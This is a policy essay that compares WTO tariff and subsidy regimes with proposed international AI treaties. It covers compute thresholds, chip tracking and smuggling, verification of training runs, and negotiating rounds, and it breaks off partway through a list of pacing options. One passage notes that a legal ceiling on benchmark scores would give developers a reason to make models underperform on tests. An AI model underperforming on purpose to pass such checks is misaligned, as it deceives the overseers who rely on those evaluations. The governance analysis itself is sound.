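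For each mode, the member lists any limits on market access and any ways it treats foreign suppliers worse than its own. "None" means there are no limits, and "unbound" means the member promises nothing. An invented entry for accountancy might have "none" for online services, "foreign ownership up to 49%" for branches and "unbound" for visiting staff. Members use numbers only where they make sense, as with the 49%. If a member leaves a sector out, it has made no commitment to open it.

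One weakness of lists is that people disagree about what the words mean. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" in its schedule. When Antigua complained about American restrictions on online gambling, the United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling, but it lost that argument. The WTO's handbook explains that judges read a schedule like any other part of a treaty and look for the common intention of all the members, so one government's private understanding of its promise doesn't count.

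### Thresholds for training compute

Most proposals for AI agreements use training compute as their main unit. A common approximation for large language models is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers choose both numbers before training, so they can estimate the total in advance.

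The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
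| New training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Connected group of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. The example model above would be at three times the ban's threshold, and so would DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues also put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. The draft lets people keep using those models, but the lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues describe all the figures as best guesses.

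They also had to decide how to count operations. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and one precise operation takes as much work as several rough ones. Under the draft, a developer counts the higher of two numbers: the actual number of operations, or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision. This serves the same purpose as the rules on customs value, since it stops a developer from lowering the total by choosing a convenient way to count.

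*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which any model above a compute threshold would go through audits and governments would pause its development if the risk was unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it.

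They may have avoided a figure because the proposals they review differ so widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times the lowest. Domestic thresholds have mostly been higher. The EU's is 10²⁵, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes, since a limit that triggers a report can be lower than one that triggers a ban. But much of the spread reflects ignorance about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

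### How a FLOP figure loses its meaning

Unlike a kilogram of honey, a given amount of training compute becomes more useful every year, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times as much compute today, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

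The result depends heavily on the rate. Over four years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 if it only halves each year, and by a factor of 625 if it falls fivefold each year. The rate is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of average progress. The 2024 estimate may now be too low, because AI systems can help find better algorithms.

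The limit on chips would weaken too. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to track groups of chips a third as large each year, falling from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and less than a single chip after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. This is their main reason for wanting to ban research into better training methods, the most controversial part of their draft. Without that ban, the same number of chips could produce more capable models each year.

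The alternative is to keep changing the number. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review it at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that it might need revision every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let a majority of a 15-member council decide.

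The veto makes the draft easier for the two powers to accept, but it could leave them with an obsolete threshold, as has happened with farm prices. A majority vote would avoid that, but then a government wouldn't know what it was agreeing to when it signed. The European Communities refused to accept a ceiling that moved with world prices, and governments may feel the same about one that moves with a committee's view of algorithms. A rule that lowers the ceiling by a known amount each year might be a reasonable compromise.

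Another problem is that compute is moving from training to use. Many recent models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers can run many copies of a model on the same task. Both improve results without adding to training compute. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 50-billion-parameter model uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A company that runs it a hundred times longer on a problem uses a hundred times as much compute, and none of it counts towards a training cap.

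Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress in recent models comes from this, because developers rarely publish the split. The line between training and use is also blurred. A developer can use an old model to write training data for a new one, and the MIRI draft's definition of a training run would probably exclude the compute used to write it. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a threshold should cover only the initial training or also later improvements and use. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft deals mainly with training, and that controls on use would have to be more invasive. If existing models are dangerous to run, a cap on training will not remove that danger.

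### Chips, power and test scores

Chips are the closest thing in AI to a traded good, because people can count them. But new chips are faster than old ones, so the MIRI draft measures computing capacity instead of the number of chips. Its unit is one H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The draft also limits memory, to make it harder to spread a large training run over many small groups of chips.

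The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared group of that size could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but would need about two years to break the ban.

A chip count, however, measures how much computing a state could do rather than how much it is doing. The same is true of data-centre capacity, usually measured in megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold about 70,000 of them. At half speed and 16-bit precision, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours. A cap that made such a run take at least a year would limit a state to about 64 H100s, which would also rule out most ordinary AI services.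 That is why the MIRI draft doesn't limit how many chips a state may own and only requires it to keep them where inspectors can watch them. Megawatts have the further drawback that newer chips do more work with the same power.

People worry about what a model can do, and test scores come closer to measuring that. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to set limits this way, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing after training is also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change the result, and that the British government's testing institute doesn't think its evaluations can certify a model as safe. A high score can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

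Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would settle for policymakers whether a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with access to it could make a bioweapon. A few such tests would be more useful in an agreement than a long list of benchmark scores, but they would be slow and expensive. A legal ceiling on scores would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the test. For now, scores seem better suited to deciding which models need a closer look than to serving as bindings.

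### Why model release has no scale

A 10% tariff is twice a 5% tariff, and negotiators can settle on 7%. A developer deciding how widely to release a model chooses among distinct options instead. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected testers, sell access through an API, let customers adjust it on the developer's servers, or publish the weights. These options run roughly from closed to open, but nobody can say how much further one goes than another, and there is no halfway point between keeping the weights private and publishing them.

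The number of users doesn't provide a scale either, because a developer can cut off a hundred million customers of a hosted service but can't recall weights that even one person has downloaded. The danger also depends on how capable the model is, so publishing the weights of a weak model may matter less than selling access to a very strong one. Theft of the weights can also move a model from the most closed category to the most open without any decision by the developer.

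The services agreement (GATS) is a better pattern than the tariff schedule. A state could list the ways of releasing a model and write its conditions beside each one, as GATS members do with the four modes of supply. It would have to expect disputes over wording, like the one over online gambling.

### An imaginary AI schedule

State X and all the figures in the following schedule are invented. The schedule assumes a gradual agreement that starts near current practice, so its ceilings are far higher than those in the MIRI draft.

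**Imaginary schedule of State X, Part I: quantities**

| Line | Activity | Unit | Level now | Bound ceiling | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | New training run | FLOP per model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Notice to other parties before any run above 10²⁵ |
| 1.2 | Further training of an existing model | FLOP per model, added up over its lifetime | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Includes compute used to write training data |
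| 1.3 | Connected group of chips outside declared sites | H100-equivalents | 400 | 100 | State X moves larger groups to declared sites before the agreement starts |
| 1.4 | Power capacity of AI data centres | Megawatts | 3,000 | Unbound | Yearly report |

**Imaginary schedule of State X, Part II: release of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP**

| Line | Form of release | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
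| 2.1 | Use by the developer's own staff | Unbound |
| 2.2 | Access through an API | Only after tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| 2.3 | Adjustment by customers on the developer's servers | Only for customers whose identity the developer has checked |
| 2.4 | Publication of weights | Not permitted |

Line 1.1 works like the honey line. A developer in State X may carry out a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 6 × 10²⁶. Since the largest run so far is 2 × 10²⁶, the ceiling doesn't restrain anyone yet, but it gives other states assurance that no one in State X will suddenly train a model ten times larger. Line 1.2 counts all further training of a model together, because otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones. Line 1.3 covers the only quantity that State X has to reduce straight away.

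If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a run at the ceiling of line 1.1 will, after one year, achieve what would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To offset this, State X would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than its developers already use. Keeping the same limit on ability would therefore require real cuts in compute within a year, even if the ceiling looks generous at the start.

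Part II has the same problem. Release has no scale of its own, so the schedule defines the models covered by the restrictions in terms of training compute. As algorithms improve, developers in State X could publish the weights of increasingly capable models while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP.

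## What can be observed at the border and inside it

Even a precisely worded promise is of little use if nobody notices when a government breaks it. The trade regime is good at exposing broken tariff promises but poor at exposing hidden subsidies. AI presents both kinds of problem, because chips have to be physically shipped across borders, while a trained model can be sent as a file.

### How a broken tariff promise comes to light

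Timor-Leste has promised not to charge more than 40% on imported honey. If its customs officers charge 45% on a $10,000 shipment, the importer gets a bill for $4,500 and can see that the published ceiling allows only $4,000. The importer can challenge the bill at home, because GATT requires members to let independent tribunals review customs decisions. It can also tell its supplier. If the supplier is a Canadian producer that stands to lose sales, it has good reason to complain to its government, which can raise the matter with Timor-Leste and eventually bring a case at the WTO.

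The WTO doesn't need inspectors in ports to detect excessive duties. A government can't collect a duty without telling somebody to pay it, so the people who lose money from the breach also have proof of it. The system is weaker against less obvious obstacles. If customs officers leave a shipment on the dock for three weeks, the importer can't prove that the delay was deliberate, and may keep quiet to stay on good terms with them.

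### Subsidies and self-reporting

Subsidies are hard to observe from abroad because nobody there is billed for them. If a government lends cheaply to a steel mill, foreign competitors may notice the mill's low prices, but they can't easily tell whether the cause is a cheap loan or better equipment. The WTO therefore requires members to report their own subsidies every two years, a process it calls notification.

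Most WTO members don't report their subsidies on time. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* gives the figures for 30 April 2026, ten months after the deadline for the 2025 reports. By then 100 members, about three in five, had not submitted theirs, and 78 had still not reported for 2023. Reporting was no better a decade earlier. Williams (2016), in *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*, found that about 16 months after the 2015 deadline, 89 members had not submitted their reports and 63 had still not reported for 2013.

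Some governments lack the staff to prepare the reports, and the WTO planned a workshop in 2026 for officials from developing countries who do this work. Members also have little incentive to report honestly, because doing so gives their rivals material for a complaint, while reporting nothing carries no serious penalty. Reporting has also started slowly under the newer agreement on fisheries subsidies, in force since September 2025. More than 110 members had accepted it, but the WTO's *Members adopt rules of procedure at first Fisheries Subsidies Committee meeting* records that only 12 had sent their first notifications about the regional fisheries bodies they belong to.

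Members also check each other's reports by asking written questions in committees, though they can't force a useful answer. At one meeting on farm support, described in the WTO's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support*, India replied to criticism by disputing the data, and the chair reminded members of unanswered questions. A member can also report a subsidy that another has left out, if it can find the evidence.

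Every member also goes through a trade policy review, every three years for the four largest traders and usually every seven for the smallest. The WTO's staff and the country's government each write a report on its policies, and the other members ask questions about both. Some members now use these reviews to press for openness about fossil fuel subsidies, according to the WTO's *Members discuss new approaches, share experiences on reforming fossil fuel subsidies* (2026). The reviews aren't meant as a basis for enforcing specific obligations, but they can embarrass a government, and they give smaller countries information they couldn't afford to collect themselves.

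An AI agreement that relied on self-reporting would probably do worse than the WTO. Governments are slow to disclose even fertiliser subsidies, and the computing they use for military or intelligence work is far more sensitive.

### Making and selling chips

Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others. The table gives a rough ranking, starting with the factory.

| Stage | What someone could check | Who could check it | Reliability |
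|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Sales and location of machines | Manufacturers and their governments | High |
| Chips | Production, sales, location | Chip companies, customs, exporting governments | High at the factory, lower after resale |
| Data centres | Size, power supply, number of chips | Foreign governments, electricity companies, inspectors | High for large sites |
| Training runs | Compute used, and its purpose | Cloud companies, inspectors on site | Low without the host's cooperation |
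| Internal use | What a developer does with its own models | Staff, inspectors on site | Low |
| Public release | Whether a model is available and what it can do | Anyone | High, but only afterwards |
| Copied weights | Very little | The owner, if it notices | Very low |

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The notes to the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It describe similar bottlenecks later in the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory these chips need. AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have far more of this memory. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count almost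 all new AI chips outside China.

Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies export controls at Georgetown University, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

### What smuggling shows about counting chips

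The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the smuggling record is the best available test of how well anyone can track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

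Epoch AI, a research organisation, made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one probably sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

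The two results are reassuringly close, but the first depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggled chips investigators find. If 300,000 chips are known, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but nobody knows whether the rate for chip smuggling is similar.

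Customs records offer another check, which resembles the tariff system because two governments separately record the same shipment. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese officials have little reason to hide these imports, since selling the chips isn't illegal in China.

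Such gaps can have innocent causes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia shows up differently in each country's figures. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work for a firm that sells data on the subject, but the customs figures are public.

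Researchers can learn a lot from other public records too. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace three routes into China, including purchases by universities.

Physical counts can also go wrong, as they did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The US government put the company on its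 export blacklist in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

Nvidia was inspecting one of its own large customers, so it had a financial interest in finding the chips. An international agreement would need auditors who don't profit from the sales.

### Tracking chips after the sale

American investigators have hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. Making chips report their location would be more systematic. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that it would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

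Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of locating chips, including video inspections and inventory software, and judged only physical inspections and "pings" adequate. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can cause one. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

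A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious limitation for an agreement on training, but it matters less for one that only requires states to keep their chips at declared sites.

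### Data centres and rented computing

A large data centre needs so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Electricity use can therefore expose false claims about where chips have gone. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which Grunewald calculates would need more than 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts of capacity in total, so it would be surprising if all the servers had stayed there.

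Outsiders can also estimate a whole country's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates for China. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services need, and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished, but the second analyst admits the agreement could be luck.

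Electricity records would not help find small sites. The strictest draft treaty would require states to declare any group of more than 16 H100s, but a group that size needs only about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

It can also be hard to tell who is using a large site. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its parent company was Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Customs officers would not see the rented chips enter China, because only data crosses the border.

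The US government extended its export controls to this kind of rental on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

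To apply the rule, chip exporters and data-centre companies have to know who their customers really are. The government is in effect asking cloud companies to do customs checks, which a Chinese developer can try to evade by using a shell company.

### Training runs and internal use

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and a data center looks much the same from outside in either case. Telling the two apart requires checking what the chips are doing.

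Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting with advance notice of large training runs, followed by usage reports from data centres and eventually inspections. Belfield also describes a proposal in which an auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was working on, so developers could keep their secrets. The method would only work if the auditor had a complete list of chips.

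Other proposals would put more people on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside employees, examine the hardware and ask staff about their projects, as inspectors do in nuclear power plants and banks. This would make a large training run much harder to hide. But an inspector who learns enough to recognise a forbidden experiment may also learn enough to help a rival copy it, and the United States and China would both worry about spies.

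*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many possible agreements could likely be verified, even if governments need verification very soon, but only with substantial political will and some participation from the countries under scrutiny. Some of the best tools don't exist yet, such as data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run models but not train them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. Overlapping checks make sense because a cheater would have to get past all of them, so none has to be perfect.

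Internal use is even harder to check than training. A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff, who could use it to write code or design the next model. There are then no customers to notice anything and no product to test. Outsiders can't identify internal use from total compute either, since a busy data centre could be serving the public or doing secret research. The imaginary State X left internal use unbound in its schedule, but a real government could promise strict limits on it and break that promise with little risk of being caught.

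### Public release and copied weights

Public release is easy to observe. If a state promises that its developers won't publish the weights of certain models, anyone with an internet connection can detect a breach and download the weights as evidence. But the harm may already be done by then, because nobody can recall the copies.

Released models can spread on a rival country's hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. Tracking the chips wouldn't have prevented this, because the models reach the data centres separately.

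Secret copying is the hardest case to observe. A model with 50 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. In January 2025 the United States created an export category for some model weights. Four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category in November 2026.

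In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the promise at their ministerial conferences. They never agreed on whether it covered the content, such as a film or a computer program, or only the act of sending it.

The ban lapsed in 2026. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reports that whether to extend it was almost the only substantive decision before ministers at the March conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and that they couldn't agree to do so. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a later meeting didn't revive it. Sixty-seven members have a separate e-commerce agreement that bans such duties among themselves, but Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a dispute over whether that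 agreement belongs in the WTO.

Members that haven't given up the right in other agreements can now tax downloads, but they would have trouble collecting the tax. A customs officer can open a box of DVDs, look up the tariff and keep the box until the importer pays. If the same film is streamed, no officer sees it, and the server may be in a third country. The government would have to get the seller or a payment company to report the sale, as many governments already do when they charge value-added tax on digital services. This can work for films because someone pays for them, but it doesn't work when a thief copies model weights or a developer gives them away, because there is no sale to report.

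### Who could complain about AI

A tariff that violates a trade commitment hurts whoever has to pay it, which gives them a reason to complain. The buyer and seller in an illegal chip sale both get what they want and have no such reason, so an AI agreement would have to rely on complaints from others.

Rival companies could help detect violations, since they understand the technology and lose out if a competitor cheats. American export officials already use tips from industry, among other sources, to find smugglers. These tips are valuable because the responsible agency has very few resources, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. A rival might notice that a competitor is buying an unusual number of chips, or that a new model is better than its declared training compute would suggest. But that is much weaker evidence than a customs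 bill, and companies also have a motive to make false accusations. An American company would also know less about a Chinese competitor than about an American one.

Cloud customers hold better evidence, but only about their own transactions, because they can't see what anyone else is doing in the same data centre. If a provider rents out a thousand chips without checking the customer's identity, the customer can prove it. Most customers would welcome the convenience, though, and wouldn't report it. The provider can see more than they can, but it would lose business by reporting a large customer, so an agreement would have to make such reports compulsory.

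Whistleblowers could see the most. A large training run needs many people over several months, and some of them will know whether it is legal. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% if 100 people know, but only 18% if 10 do. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that whistleblowers are a better safeguard against big projects than small ones.

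Unlike importers, whistleblowers risk their careers and possibly their freedom. They are also more likely to come forward in countries with a free press and strong legal protection. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose cheating in the United States more often than in China, and American negotiators would be right to object. On-site inspectors with a right to interview staff in private would reduce the imbalance, if both governments allowed it.

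### Whether concentrated chip supply is enough

Belfield thinks AI is easier to monitor than nuclear technology in at least one way, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide. Each of the nuclear industry's controlled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, has between 6 and 59. On this view, critics who describe AI as just software overlook the industrial equipment behind it.

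The smuggling figures weaken this argument less than they seem to, because the Chinese government opposes American export controls and has no reason to help enforce them. Under an agreement, China would have promised to declare its chips, so an undeclared data centre would be a breach. China could still cheat, but it would have to hide the chips from inspectors as well as from American customs officials.

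There are still good reasons for doubt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. China is also building a chip industry that doesn't depend on TSMC, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict American enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly.

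A count that began at the factory tomorrow would miss all the chips that companies have already sold. Those chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the gap would shrink with time. This is a good argument for starting the count before anyone agrees on a cap.

The stricter the cap, the more the missing chips matter. Suppose a state hid 6,600 H100s in one place, 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. At half speed they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft, in about three and a half days. They would need almost five years to pass State X's ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶. Passing that ceiling within three weeks would take about 660,000 hidden H100s, which would use more than 900 megawatts. Concentrated chip supply therefore gives a good chance of enforcing a loose cap on the largest training runs. A strict cap would need inspectors who could find a few thousand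 chips, or even a few dozen, in a country that was trying to hide them.

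## Negotiating rounds, formulas and timetables

If governments can so far enforce only a loose cap on the largest training runs, they could start with that and tighten it as verification improves. GATT's members similarly cut tariffs in stages, over eight rounds of negotiations, and much of the bargaining was about how to decide the size of each cut.

### From single products to formulas

At Geneva in 1947, governments bargained over tariffs one product at a time. Each sent its trading partners a list of tariffs it wanted them to cut, usually on goods it supplied in large amounts, and offered cuts of its own in return. GATT's *The WTO A New Organization for a New Era* (1994) records that the 23 participants completed some 123 of these negotiations in seven months. They agreed on 45,000 tariff concessions, which covered about a fifth of world trade, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*.

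This method gets harder as more countries take part. Twenty-three countries can form 253 pairs, but the 62 that took part in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s could form 1,891. Negotiators also tended to settle the easy products first and avoid the sensitive ones. The four rounds after 1947 achieved much less than the first.

In the Kennedy Round, negotiators switched to a linear cut. They started from a 50% cut to every industrial tariff, so a 40% tariff would become 20% and a 10% tariff would become 5%. Governments then argued about which products to leave out instead of which to put in. The exceptions reduced the average cut to about 35%, still far more than in the previous few rounds.

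A linear cut leaves high tariffs high, and countries with low tariffs complained about this. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, many governments therefore used a formula that Switzerland had proposed:

New rate = A × old rate / (A + old rate)

A is a number that the negotiators choose. The table compares the two methods, with A set at 14.

| Old tariff | After a 50% linear cut | After the Swiss formula | Size of the Swiss cut |
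|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.8% | 42% |
| 14% | 7% | 7% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 10.4% | 74% |
| 100% | 50% | 12.3% | 88% |

The Swiss formula cuts high tariffs much more than low ones and leaves no tariff above its coefficient, A. Once governments have accepted the formula, they bargain mostly over A and the exceptions.

The Tokyo Round cuts took effect over eight years. If made in equal steps, a cut from 40% to 10.4% would lower a tariff by 3.7 percentage points a year, leaving it at about 25% after four years. The phase-in gave factories and workers time to adjust, and governments didn't have to negotiate again before each step.

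### How long the rounds took

| Round | Dates | Months | Countries | Main results on tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April–October 1947 | 7 | 23 | 45,000 concessions |
| Annecy | April–August 1949 | 5 | 13 | 5,000 concessions |
| Torquay | September 1950–April 1951 | 8 | 38 | 8,700 concessions |
| Geneva | January–May 1956 | 5 | 26 | Cuts worth $2.5 billion |
| Dillon | September 1960–July 1962 | 22 | 26 | 4,400 concessions |
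| Kennedy | May 1964–June 1967 | 37 | 62 | Concessions on $40 billion of trade |
| Tokyo | September 1973–November 1979 | 74 | 102 | Average industrial tariff in nine major markets cut from 7.0% to 4.7% |
| Uruguay | September 1986–December 1993 | 87 | 123 | Average cut of 40% |

The later rounds took longer partly because they had more participants and covered harder subjects, such as subsidies and services. Ministers gave the Uruguay Round four years, but failed to finish it when they met in Brussels in December 1990. Finishing it took three more years and required both a farm deal between the United States and the European Communities and a deadline from the US Congress.

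Negotiators put up with such large packages because they can trade concessions in one area for gains in another. A government that would find it hard to defend a cut in farm protection can point to what its exporters gained elsewhere. But the WTO calls the evidence on packages inconclusive. Single-sector talks on maritime transport failed after two years, while those on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services all succeeded in 1997.

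Ministers launched the next round in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001 and planned to finish by January 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization* describes how they agreed in December 2005 to use a Swiss formula for industrial tariffs, then spent years disagreeing over the draft text. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, pointed out that developing countries tend to have higher tariffs, so the formula would make them cut more. A 2008 draft tried to solve this with coefficients of 8 for developed countries and 20 to 25 for developing ones.

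Another difficulty was that the formula applied to bound rates, not to the lower rates that countries actually charged. Suppose a country had bound a tariff at 35% but was charging 14%. A coefficient of 25 would have lowered the ceiling to 14.6%, so the country could still have charged 14%. Foreign exporters would have gained some certainty but no extra sales. Members eventually agreed on a few parts of the Doha agenda, including customs procedures in 2013, but they never concluded the round.

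The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 didn't revive the talks. Cameroon, the host, later told other members that most ministers had left after about two days, before decisions were due, as they had at the three previous conferences. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) finds no real progress in any official WTO negotiation for at least two years. Smaller groups of members have made progress, but other members have blocked their agreements from becoming part of the WTO. On 30 November the Director-General said that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next conference is due in 2028.

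### Plans for pacing AI

The AI proposals closest to a series of negotiating rounds are plans for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

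The group then worked out how the United States could begin alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

- Pause all improvement of frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Make companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, and adjust these shares as auditors measure the models' capabilities.
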